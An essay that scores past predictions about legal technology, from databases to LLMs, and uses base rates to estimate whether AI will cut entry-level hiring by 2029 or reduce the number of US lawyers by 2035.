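| Curl and colleagues, 2026 | Without reform, AI will not make legal outcomes cheaper | None | Prices | Total cost of similar disputes before and after AI | Cannot be scored: no such measure exists |
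| Arbel, cited by Curl and colleagues, 2026 | AI multiplies the volume of litigation by two to five | None | Use, by the public | Self-represented federal suits up about 80%; all federal civil filings up about 3% on Cohen-Sasson's count | Cannot be scored yet |
| A lawyer cited by Curl and colleagues, 2026 | AI could replace traditional lawyers | 2035 | Jobs | US legal employment at a record in October 2026 | Cannot be scored: "could" rules nothing out |

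## Which predictions held, and why enthusiasts and sceptics both erred

LLMs have been in wide use for only four years, so it is too early to judge their effect on prices and jobs. The older technologies have been around for ten to fifty years, long enough to compare what people expected with what happened.

### Seven technologies at four levels

The table gives one prominent claim about each technology. The next four columns show how far it had got by December 2026, including at levels the forecaster didn't mention. In the column for prices and jobs, "no" means only that the number of lawyers did not fall, because nobody has measured prices well enough to score them for each technology. A technology reached *ordinary use* if most of the people it suited used it routinely.

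| Technology | Claim | Capability | Use | Task change | Prices and jobs | From launch to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal databases | Computer search will spread as a supplement to other research (bar association workshop, 1976) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 10 years at large US firms |
| Email | It will become the main channel between lawyer and client (Susskind, 1996) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | About 5 years at large US firms |
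| Expert systems | AI will begin to bring substantial benefits in the 1990s (Susskind, 1990) | In part | In part | No | No | Not reached among lawyers after 38 years |
| Online legal forms | Practice rules will not stop machines (McGinnis and Pearce, 2014) | Yes | In part | In part | No | Not reached after 25 years, except perhaps for simple company papers |
| Predictive coding | One lawyer will do the discovery work of 500 (Lynch, 2011) | Yes | In part | In part | No | Not reached 14 years after the first court approval |
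| Watson and ROSS | A legal Watson could replace first-year associates in five to ten years (35% of law firm leaders, 2015) | In part | No | No | No | Never; ROSS closed in 2021 |
| Smart contracts | They will replace lawyers (Blockgeeks, 2016) | In part | In part | No | No | Not reached in legal practice after 11 years |
| LLMs (unfinished) | AI will fully automate most of a lawyer's computer-based tasks by August 2027 (Suleyman, 2026) | In part so far | In part so far | In part so far | No fall so far | Unfinished after 4 years |

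All seven older technologies could do at least part of the task, and six found some lasting use, but none reduced the number of lawyers. Hourly billing also survived. Karl Chapman, who founded Riverview Law in 2011 to sell legal work at fixed prices, thought that clients, who control the spending, would soon tire of paying by the hour. Eleven years later, in Artificial Lawyer's *Predictions We Got Wrong + Those We Got Right*, Chapman conceded that hourly billing was "still alive and kicking".

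Individual predictions show the same pattern. Of the 37 predictions about these seven technologies in the earlier tables, ten held, six held in part, eleven failed and ten cannot be scored. All four scorable forecasts that jobs would disappear failed outright, but none of the three scorable claims about capability did.

### How the base rate depends on the question

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple way to estimate a rate from a few cases. If something happened in *k* of *n* cases, the estimated chance that it will happen in the next case is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if there had been one extra success and one extra failure. Without that adjustment, seven failures in seven cases would give a success rate of 0%, and seven is too few cases to justify certainty about the eighth.

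| Question about the next technology | Earlier cases | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will the number of lawyers fall? | 0 of 7 | 1/9, or 11% |
| Will it reach ordinary use? | 2 of 7 | 3/9, or 33% |
| Will it find lasting use somewhere, inside or outside law firms? | 6 of 7 | 7/9, or 78% |

People can therefore cite the same seven cases as evidence that legal technology usually disappoints or that it usually catches on. Adding a five-year deadline lowers the rate again. Only email reached ordinary use that quickly, so the estimated chance of a technology doing so is 2/9, or 22%.

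The 11% is a very rough number. With no cases, Laplace's rule gives 50%, and few people would think a new piece of software has a 50% chance of shrinking the legal profession. A common variant, which adds half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, gives 6%. Even if one in three such technologies really did cut the number of lawyers, seven in a row would still fail to do so by chance about 6% of the time.

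The answer also depends on which jobs are counted. The table omits desktop computers because the cynics who called them expensive paperweights are unnamed. But the number of legal secretary jobs fell after lawyers got computers on their desks, and software probably contributed. If we add that case and ask whether a technology helped to shrink any occupation in law offices, the answer is yes in one case out of eight, or 20% by Laplace's rule.

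A fall in the number of lawyers is also a demanding test, because rising demand can offset a large saving in hours. The zero in the first row is therefore evidence only that no earlier technology saved more hours of work than growing demand added.

### Why seven cases are worth fewer than seven

The calculation treats the seven cases as separate trials, but they were not independent. Most of the evidence comes from one country, where lawyers mostly billed by the hour throughout and legal work grew for reasons unrelated to computers. If that growth was strong enough to hide any loss of work, it would have done so in all seven cases. Four of the technologies also drew their boldest forecasts between 2011 and 2016, so those forecasts were tested against the same job market. Some participants were involved in more than one case. IBM promoted both Watson and blockchain, and BakerHostetler licensed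 ROSS and then helped to found the blockchain consortium.

A crude correction is to count periods instead of products. The seven products span three periods (the 1970s and 1980s, the 1990s and 2000s, and the years since 2010), and the number of lawyers did not fall in any of them. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of a fall in the next period.

The cases discussed here are also drawn from technologies that people talked about. Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of technology forecasts and concluded that nobody noticed some major technologies even as they became mainstream, and that many others died (summarised in *Worth Reading*, 2020). Both kinds are hard to find afterwards. Artificial Lawyer's contributors mentioned several changes that few forecasters had publicised, including software that lets lawyers build simple applications without programming, and law firms' slow move to storing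 files on remote servers. Alex Herrity of Adidas had expected voice assistants to spread in legal work, but saw almost none.

These recollections cannot be used to estimate how often predictions came true, because the site asked each person for one prediction that had come true and one that had not, which guarantees a success rate of about half.

### How forecasts in other fields have done

Legal predictions can be compared with larger collections of forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 761 usable forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Researchers could establish the outcomes of 435. They counted a forecast as successful if the gap between the predicted and actual dates was no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between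 1997 and 2003.

By that standard, 35% succeeded, including 37% of the technology forecasts and 18% of those about the economy. Of the 27 scorable legal predictions, ten held, also 37%. The match is partly luck, because the scoring rules differ. For example, Susskind expected email to prevail over "the next 20 years or so". If that meant a target date of 2016, the prediction would be right under Mullins's rule only if email prevailed between 2010 and 2022, and it may well have done so earlier. If it meant a range starting in 1996, the prediction was right.

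Mullins also found that events were as likely to come early as late, which is evidence against the idea that technology always takes longer than people expect. Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert opinion. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so the low figure may reflect that report more than experts in general. Still, most predictions about legal technology were expert opinion, and very few came from measured trends.

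Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, as they have been in law. Specialists' predictions about their own subject were no more accurate than other people's.

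Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about AI in 2026 is a recent example. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the essay's technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change. Kokotajlo disagrees with the newsletter about AI's future, but he conceded the point.

Wise also found that predictions of change and predictions of no change were equally accurate. In law the sceptics did somewhat better, since five of their seven scorable predictions held. But three of the five were forecasts that lawyers would keep their jobs, made when legal employment was rising.

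Computing has been easier to forecast than most fields. Albright (2002) examined 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967. According to Open Philanthropy's later review, eight experts graded each forecast. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications passed, against less than half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers were already visibly becoming cheaper and more powerful in 1967. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* likewise found that forecasts about information technologies were significantly more accurate than those about physical ones.

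McGinnis and Pearce relied on the same trend in computing power when they predicted that software would learn difficult legal tasks. They had good precedent for their confidence in what software would be able to do, but they could not use the trend to predict when a law firm would change its prices.

Picking the technologies that will matter is even harder. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the 40 "breakthrough" technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to measure. By about 2015, only four of the other 33 had annual sales above $10 billion, compared with at least eight technologies the magazine had left out, including smartphones and cloud computing. Sales are an imperfect measure, since a free service can be widely used and still have low sales.

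Vague wording limits all these studies, and some forecasts can't be scored even when they give a date. In Law360's *8 Bold Legal Technology Predictions For 2024* (2023), Chris Dralla of the legal software company TypeLaw predicted that a lawyer would file the first AI-written brief at the US Supreme Court in 2024 and that the court would not realise AI had written it. If he was right, there would be no public record of it.

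### What the enthusiasts got wrong

The law firm leaders who imagined a legal Watson replacing first-year associates mistook one task for the whole job. ROSS did legal research, which was only a small part of those associates' work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made the same mistake about medicine in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016, according to Prospect. Growth at one hospital doesn't rule out a decline across the profession, but Hinton has withdrawn the forecast.

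Predictions about expert systems erred by treating a demonstration as evidence of future use. The nationality program answered the question about Peter correctly and explained its reasoning, which was an achievement in 1983. But the people giving a demonstration choose the question, supply clean facts and do not charge for their time. An ordinary user needs someone to update the rules whenever the law changes. Ron Friedmann wrote on Prism Legal that a few commercial systems had taken more than 15 years to emerge.

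Blockchain's supporters mistook membership of the Global Legal Blockchain Consortium for demand. More than 300 organisations joined, but a law firm could join, announce it and carry on as before. Paying for a product, or giving up an old system for it, would have been better evidence of demand. Conan Hines of Clifford Chance, who never expected blockchain to disrupt law, noticed that firms were increasingly running innovation through their marketing departments. He took this to mean that "firms really want to promote the innovation they can't deliver". Funding can also mislead, because investors are themselves betting on a forecast.

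### When cheaper work means more work

Mike Lynch's forecast that the law would employ fewer people assumed that lawyers would read about as many documents as before. If software halves the time each document takes, lawyers work fewer hours only if the number of documents less than doubles. If it more than doubles, total hours rise. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*, after the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

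Discovery is especially prone to this, because one side's request creates work for the other. Lawyers used paperwork to burden their opponents long before email. Curl and colleagues retell the story of a party that printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make the other side's lawyers ill. They also cite an estimate that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial, though it comes from a defence lawyers' association, which has an interest in the matter. American court rules also require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so as the cost of reviewing a document falls, a judge may reasonably allow more of them.

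Debt collection shows why more cases need not mean more work for lawyers. Technology let collectors buy up old debts and file lawsuits cheaply, and the number of such suits in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Lawyers therefore spent less time on these suits in total if their time per suit fell by more than 57%. A fall that large is plausible when a computer fills in the form and most defendants never respond, but nobody seems to have measured it.

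The consultancy Sikich overlooks this possibility in *AI in Legal Will Make America More Litigious, Not Less*, which argues that cheaper legal work always raises the total demand for lawyers. One of its examples is lawsuits over access for disabled people, which rose from 2,722 in 2013 to 8,667 in 2025. These figures show that litigation can grow quickly, but they don't measure how many lawyers worked on the cases or for how long, and many things besides cheaper drafting could have caused the rise.

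Demand for wills did not grow when online forms made a basic will cheap. The share of American adults with a will fell slightly between 2005 and 2021. A low price does not make people want a second will, and many avoid the subject altogether. Litigants, by contrast, can nearly always use another motion or another batch of documents. Anyone who predicts that cheaper legal work will create or eliminate jobs therefore has to explain who would buy more of it, or why nobody would.

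### What the sceptics got wrong

Some sceptics took slow adoption to mean that adoption would never come. Even Mead, which owned and sold Lexis, apparently left small law firms to its rival West because it believed they could never afford a legal database. That view fit the prices of the time, but it became wrong when terminals and connections got cheaper.

Philip Leith was mostly right about expert systems, but he was wrong to play down natural language processing in 2010 because the first methods had failed. Funk's scorecard shows why his doubts looked reasonable. *Technology Review* had named natural language processing a breakthrough in 2001, but its sales were still only $1 billion to $5 billion by about 2015. LLMs came out of that field a few years later, using a method that needed no hand-written rules.

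Others counted only lawyers. Moini argued that the profession grew after every new technology, which is true of lawyers but leaves out the people who typed for them. Friedmann mentioned secretaries in 2016, but only as an exception, and wrote in the same article that he could not see how new technologies would be "any different than the past". Contract lawyers who review documents are even easier to miss, because official statistics do not count them separately.

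Sceptics also mistook current limits for lasting ones. In Artificial Lawyer's December 2022 survey, Carla Swansburg of the legal services company ClearyX agreed with "the majority" that AI would not take over legal drafting any time soon, though she thought language models had potential "lurking under the surface". Electra Japonas, who runs a contract-design business, had hoped for more from AI and blamed its slow progress on the unstructured way lawyers write contracts. Both accurately described the tools they knew, as the critics of email had in 1996. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT only weeks earlier, and GPT-4, which could read and draft unstructured contracts, followed in March 2023.

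### Does the hype cycle explain the record?

The best-known general account of technological disappointment is the *hype cycle*, a curve that the research company Gartner has published since the 1990s. Expectations rise quickly after a new technology appears, reach a peak, collapse into a trough, then recover as people learn what the technology is good for. In the final stage, which Gartner calls the "Plateau of Productivity", mainstream adoption grows rapidly.

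Enthusiasts can use Gartner's hype cycle curve to explain away any disappointment as a stage on the way to success. David Gerard makes this objection on his blog and adds that Gartner did not derive the curve from empirical studies. Researchers who looked for the pattern have had mixed results. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched for it in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, concluded from 20 years of the charts that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

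The legal cases fit the curve poorly. Databases and email had doubters at first, but no known collapse in expectations before they spread. Expectations for Watson peaked and did not recover. Blockchain in law firms peaked around 2018, and the product that survived, a register for proving that documents have not changed, is much smaller than its supporters had promised. Expert systems fit best, with great excitement in the 1980s, disappointment in the 1990s and a modest return as compliance tools by 2016. Predictive coding received a burst of publicity in 2011, but the surveys since 2022 show a slow climb without a trough.

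Even for expert systems, the hype cycle's timing does not help a forecaster. Gartner says innovations typically take three to five years to move through the cycle, though some "fall off along the way". But in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Gartner analyst Mark Raskino gave a range of 10 to 30 years. With a range that wide, someone selling a failed product can claim for decades that it is still in the trough.

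Three specialists at Redgrave Data, a legal technology company, told Law360 that 2024 would bring a "correction" in which the hype about LLMs gave way and lawyers became more discerning. Lawyers may well have become more discerning, but they did not use the tools less. The share of American in-house legal staff reporting any use more than doubled between Everlaw's 2024 and 2025 surveys.

### AI as normal technology

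Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain more about the gap between the first two levels. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They think this is because each stage between a new method and its effects has its own speed limit, not because AI's abilities will stop improving.

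A review on the legal site Jotwell illustrates the stages with an example from law. Building a better language model is *invention*, using it to power a new research tool is *innovation*, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is *diffusion*.

AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that continues the essay, adds that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that a tool can be available to everyone while few people rely on it. In one American survey, most doctors used AI, but this included having it type up dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. Predictive coding shows the same gap. David Carns of the e-discovery company Casepoint said in 2022 that it had become a standard feature of most e-discovery platforms, but about a third of the specialists in the 2026 survey used it in most of their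 cases.

The seven legal cases broadly support this account. Lexis could search case law ten years before large firms commonly used it, and courts approved predictive coding long before most litigators tried it. The delays came from prices, professional habits, the billable hour and the need for training, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Some of the delays, however, came from weaknesses in the tools. Expert systems spread slowly because specialists had to write every rule, and predictive coding saved little in small cases because lawyers had to retrain it for each one. A more capable tool removes such obstacles without reforming the profession. The internet is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since most large US firms began offering it for research within three years. They can correctly reply that research was an easy use that left the firms' business unchanged.

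A harder problem is that almost no evidence could disprove the theory. Its proponents say that many readers find it nearly tautological, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. This is consistent with a claim about the pace of social change, but it means that only slow measures such as prices, jobs and working methods can test the theory, and the effects of LLMs on those are not yet complete.

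Critics mostly object that the past may be the wrong guide. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is popular because people want it to be true, and warns that superintelligent AI could bring changes on a different scale. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, thinks the argument depends on whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement cannot remove external obstacles such as regulation.

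Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about how far AI can surpass human ability. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the teams' remaining error is unavoidable. Alexander sees no reason why evolution should have brought human forecasting close to its limit. The disagreement matters to litigators because they advise clients to settle or fight based on how they expect a judge or jury to decide.

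The two camps have since found some agreement. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), they expected AI's economic impact to be comparable to the internet's. The internet became an ordinary part of legal work within a few years, and the number of lawyers kept rising.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Their position differs from the original essay mainly in emphasis, since that essay already described electricity as both normal and transformative. They criticise bans on AI legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. The legal record supports their view of the pace for tools that did a small part of a lawyer's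 work. None of the seven tools could do most of that work, so the record does not show how fast a profession would change if one could.

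## How to judge a new claim about AI in law

Most people who come across a claim about AI and lawyers cannot test the software or see a law firm's accounts, but they can make a rough estimate from past cases by taking five steps in order and writing down each number.

1. Rewrite the claim so that it names one of the four levels, a measure that somebody publishes and a date. If the claim fits several levels, write a version for each.
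2. Choose two or three reference classes, at least one of them from outside law. The legal cases share a country, a way of billing and a growing market, so their agreement proves less than it seems to.
3. Take a base rate from each class. If the rates disagree, keep them apart, because the gap shows how much depends on the choice of class.
4. Adjust for evidence about this case and record how far each piece moves the estimate. A bar exam score can move an estimate about capability a long way, but it should hardly move one about jobs.
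5. Name something that would change the estimate substantially and that people will be able to see before the deadline.

The answer can depend on the measure chosen in step 1. Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* reports that US legal services had 21,700 more jobs in July 2026 than a year earlier, but that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired fewer graduates from the Class of 2025. Someone could cite the first finding to argue that AI creates legal jobs, or the second to argue that it destroys them.

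### Will AI replace entry-level lawyers by 2029?

Oliver Roberts edits the National Law Review's coverage of AI, helps run a law firm's AI practice and founded an AI company. In December 2024, he predicted in *What to Expect in 2025* (Roberts, 2024) that "AI will replace entry-level lawyers within the next 5 years", that is, by the end of 2029.

Roberts also wrote that managing attorneys and associates would always review the final work, and expected firms to cut staff or move lawyers to quality control. An associate who moves to checking a program's drafts still has a job, though the work is different, so the prediction should be stated in four versions.

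| Level | What would have to be true by the end of 2029 | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In blind-graded tests, software does research, first drafts and document review at least as well as first-year lawyers | 85–95% |
| Task change | At most large US firms, software does the first version of that work and juniors mainly check it | 50–80% |
| Jobs, in part | Firms with more than 500 lawyers hire less than half as many graduates from the Class of 2029 as from the Class of 2025, mainly because of AI | 2–12% |
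| Jobs, entirely | Those firms hire almost no new graduates | 1% or less |

The capability version has nearly come true, since AI products outscored lawyers on legal research in Vals AI's 2025 test. The third version is closest to what most readers would think "replace" means, and it needs the most work.

The closest comparisons for the new claim are earlier forecasts that technology would eliminate legal jobs. All four that can be scored failed, which gives the new claim a 17% chance by Laplace's rule. One of them, that a legal Watson could replace first-year associates, was almost the same prediction. The rate is much lower for occupations in general. James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010, elevator operator. However, legal employment can also fall steeply for reasons other than AI. It did so after the recession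 of 2007–09, according to Best Law Firms' *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*, so any five-year period has perhaps one chance in four of including a steep fall not caused by AI, which is higher than either of the other rates.

The most important fact in this case is that large American firms recruit about two years ahead. Students who will graduate in 2029 began law school in the autumn of 2026, and firms will pick many of them during 2027. AI therefore has about a year, not three, to affect those hiring decisions.

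Three things would have to happen in turn. First, firms would have to conclude by the end of 2027 that software can reliably do most of a first-year lawyer's desk work, which has perhaps a 50% to 80% chance. Second, they would have to reorganise their work around it before they finish recruiting. This is much less likely, perhaps 10% to 25%, because firms have bought the tools quickly but changed little about how they bill or staff cases. Third, they would have to halve their intake instead of giving juniors other work, which seems to have a 30% to 50% chance. Multiplying these estimates gives a 1.5% to 10% chance that all three happen.

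Estimates from chains like this tend to be too low, because forecasters forget other routes to the same result. Firms could use a recession as an excuse to cut, or they could withdraw offers, as some did in 2009. Raising the range to 2–12% allows for these other routes.

Other people's estimates support the same conclusion. In The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026), 20.2% of 84 respondents thought AI was likely to replace entry-level lawyers within five years, and 58.3% did not. The respondents came from the editor's own network and knew more about AI than most lawyers do, which might make them more likely to agree with the prediction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 13 people expected the number of law graduates finding full-time, long-term jobs that require the bar exam to be about 2.5% higher in 2030 than for the Class of 2022, according to an undated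 summary beside casens's question *How much will the average degree of automation change* (2021).

The first good evidence will be the size of large firms' 2028 summer programmes, from which they will hire most of their Class of 2029 graduates. If those programmes shrink by a third while the firms' revenue keeps growing, the 2–12% range will be far too low.

### Is past legal technology the right comparison?

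That estimate depends mostly on the short deadline, so treating AI as a new kind of technology would not raise it much. For a ten-year forecast, the choice of reference class matters far more.

The best reason to expect a break with the past is that one tool can now attempt so much of a lawyer's work. Research and document review together took less than 5% of large firms' billed hours in the invoices Remus and Levy studied, so even perfect software for both could not have reduced the number of lawyers by much. The seven earlier technologies each reached a small part of the work, so we would expect them to leave headcount unchanged. Their record is therefore weak evidence about a tool that can read, research, argue and draft. A language model also takes little effort to start using, whereas lawyers had to train predictive coding afresh for every case.

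Fast uptake is a weaker reason. The best household evidence comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, whose surveys for *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) copied questions that the US Census Bureau had once asked about computers. In August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. About 20% used a personal computer three years after the first IBM PC, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. At work, however, the 2024 survey found that generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC.

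The comparison with PCs also favors AI, because a PC cost well over a thousand dollars in 1981, while a chatbot is free and runs on a phone people already own. The surveys count any use, however slight, and in 2025 workers used generative AI for only about 6% of their working hours.

The internet spread through the legal profession almost as quickly as generative AI has, and it did not reduce the number of lawyers. Fast adoption alone is therefore not a reason to treat AI as different from earlier technologies.

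AI's rising capability is harder to match with a precedent. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold in a year. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. No earlier legal technology improved nearly this fast after lawyers had started using it.

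These are mostly software tasks, though. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who present the curve as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautioned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

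Whether a model saves a lawyer time depends on how reliable it is and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a model gets a 27-hour task right half the time, so it needs two attempts on average. A programmer who can check each attempt in two hours by running tests spends four hours instead of 27. A lawyer may have to read the cases to check a memo. If that takes 15 hours per attempt, the lawyer spends 30 hours, which is longer than writing the memo alone. But if the model is right 90% of the time, the lawyer's average falls to about 17 hours. A tool that has saved lawyers no time for years can therefore become useful quite suddenly as its reliability improves. METR also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap between programming and law may not protect lawyers for long.

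The other reasons to expect continuity don't depend on the software. Lawyers answer for what they file, and courts can punish them for it. Hourly billing discourages firms from saving time, and many clients want a person to rely on. Lawyers can also defend themselves politically. On Metaculus' *Lawyers and Law Clerks* page, the forecaster Yann Riviere expects law to be among the first professions to win complete protection from AI, "even in some cases if it means making things worse for everyone". Another forecaster, Nathan Metzger, thinks that without that protection, software will replace many lawyers, though never all, because people need someone to hold accountable.

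These obstacles protect some lawyers much better than others. A court needs one responsible lawyer to sign a brief, and that lawyer can supervise a program instead of four associates. Clients who insist on human judgement generally mean the partner's. So liability and trust are good reasons to expect the profession to survive, but poor reasons to expect it to keep hiring juniors. Even if Roberts's prediction has not come true by 2029, it could still do so some years later.

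Earlier legal technologies are still a good guide to how slowly firms change their prices and staffing, but a poor guide to how much of the work an AI tool will be able to do. This limitation matters more the longer the forecast.

### Will there be 5% more lawyers in 2035?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes new ten-year projections every year. The latest, *Employment Projections* (2026), shows all US jobs growing by 3.5% from 2025 to 2035 and legal occupations as a group by 2.9%. For lawyers alone, The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026) gives the bureau's figure as 5%. Lawyers make up most of the legal group, so the 2.9% and 5% figures together imply almost no growth among paralegals and other legal staff.

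The level here is jobs, the measure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own count, which includes the self-employed, and the date is 2035. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the bureau explains that its projections are "not intended to be a forecast". They describe what would happen if technology and productivity advanced as they have in the past. The staff adjust for AI only where they find convincing evidence, and they concentrated those adjustments in a few areas, including legal services. Citing the 5% as proof that AI will not replace lawyers is circular, because the bureau assumed from the start that progress would be roughly normal.

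The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection for lawyer employment changed little from one edition to the next, even though language models changed a great deal in that time. The bureau projected growth of 5.2% for 2023–33, according to its *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), and 4% for 2024–34.

Past growth supports the projection. The number of lawyers' jobs grew by about 8.5% a decade between 2008 and 2024. The bureau's record on lawyers is also good, though there is little evidence to go on. Its *Employment by occupation* table for 2010–20 projected growth of about 10%, which is roughly what happened.

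The answer is very different if the comparison class is office jobs whose main task software learned to do. The number of legal secretaries fell by roughly a quarter between 2011 and 2022. The bureau expects jobs for typists to fall by 34% by 2035, though TechInformed notes that AI is not the only reason. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expect the occupations most exposed to AI to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. They also expect total US employment to fall by about 3%, whereas the bureau projects growth.

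The estimate therefore depends on how likely a break is. Suppose a break means software doing most of a lawyer's desk work with little checking, at most firms, by the early 2030s. Without a break, the old base rate of 11% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the number of lawyers will fall. With one, 70% seems reasonable rather than a higher figure, since cheaper services could still bring in many new clients and lawyers might obtain legal protection. If a break has a 25% chance, the overall chance of a fall is 0.75 × 11% + 0.25 × 70%, or 26%. If a break has a 60% chance, the result is 46%.

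A reasonable estimate is therefore a 25% to nearly 50% chance that there will be fewer lawyers in 2035 than in 2025. Plausible outcomes run from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 10%, so the bureau's projected 5% rise is well inside the range but in its upper half. Almost all of the range's width comes from the probability of a break from past patterns, and counting past legal technologies cannot narrow it.

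If AI ended entry-level hiring across the profession by 2029, the 5% projection would also almost certainly fail. The bureau's previous edition projected about 31,500 openings for lawyers a year, according to its page on lawyers. Growth accounted for only about 3,600 of them, and the other 28,000 or so came from people retiring or leaving for other work. If employers filled none of the openings from 2030 to 2035, the number of lawyers would fall by about 140,000, or 16%, even with no lay-offs. If they filled half of them, it would still fall by about 7%.

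If the number of lawyers fell two years in a row outside a recession, that would be a strong sign of a break with the past. The count would have to include the self-employed, because a lawyer who leaves a firm to practise alone with the help of AI disappears from payroll figures but is still a lawyer. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as lawyers* lists a move to solo practice as something that could depress its measure.

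### Claims about other professions

The five steps work for any occupation, and so does the arithmetic of openings, since a profession can shrink quickly just by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now also ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, combining three outside estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot for. The ranking helps with only the first two levels. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) calls the effects on employment "highly uncertain".

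The gap between what AI can do and how much it is used also exists outside law. HR Dive reports on an Anthropic study that found actual use of AI was still far below what it could theoretically do. In the study's example, AI "can grade homework but not manage a classroom". A forecast about teachers has to separate those tasks, just as a forecast about associates has to separate drafting from advising.

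Most of the evidence used in step 4 does not carry over to other occupations. Programmers need no licence, can test much of what a model writes and work on the kind of task that METR measures, so a claim about their jobs needs a larger adjustment for capability and a smaller one for regulation. Doctors share lawyers' licensing and liability, but medicine mostly lacks the escalation that has kept litigators busy, in which each side's work creates more work for the other. Large American law firms recruit two years ahead, but an employer that hires month by month could cut its intake much sooner.

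Customers can also leave a profession before it changes. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) uses photographic process workers as a precedent. People bought digital cameras and stopped bringing in film, so employers did not need to automate the darkroom. The legal equivalent is someone who asks a chatbot for help and files a lawsuit without a lawyer. The federal courts count the lawsuits filed without a lawyer every year.
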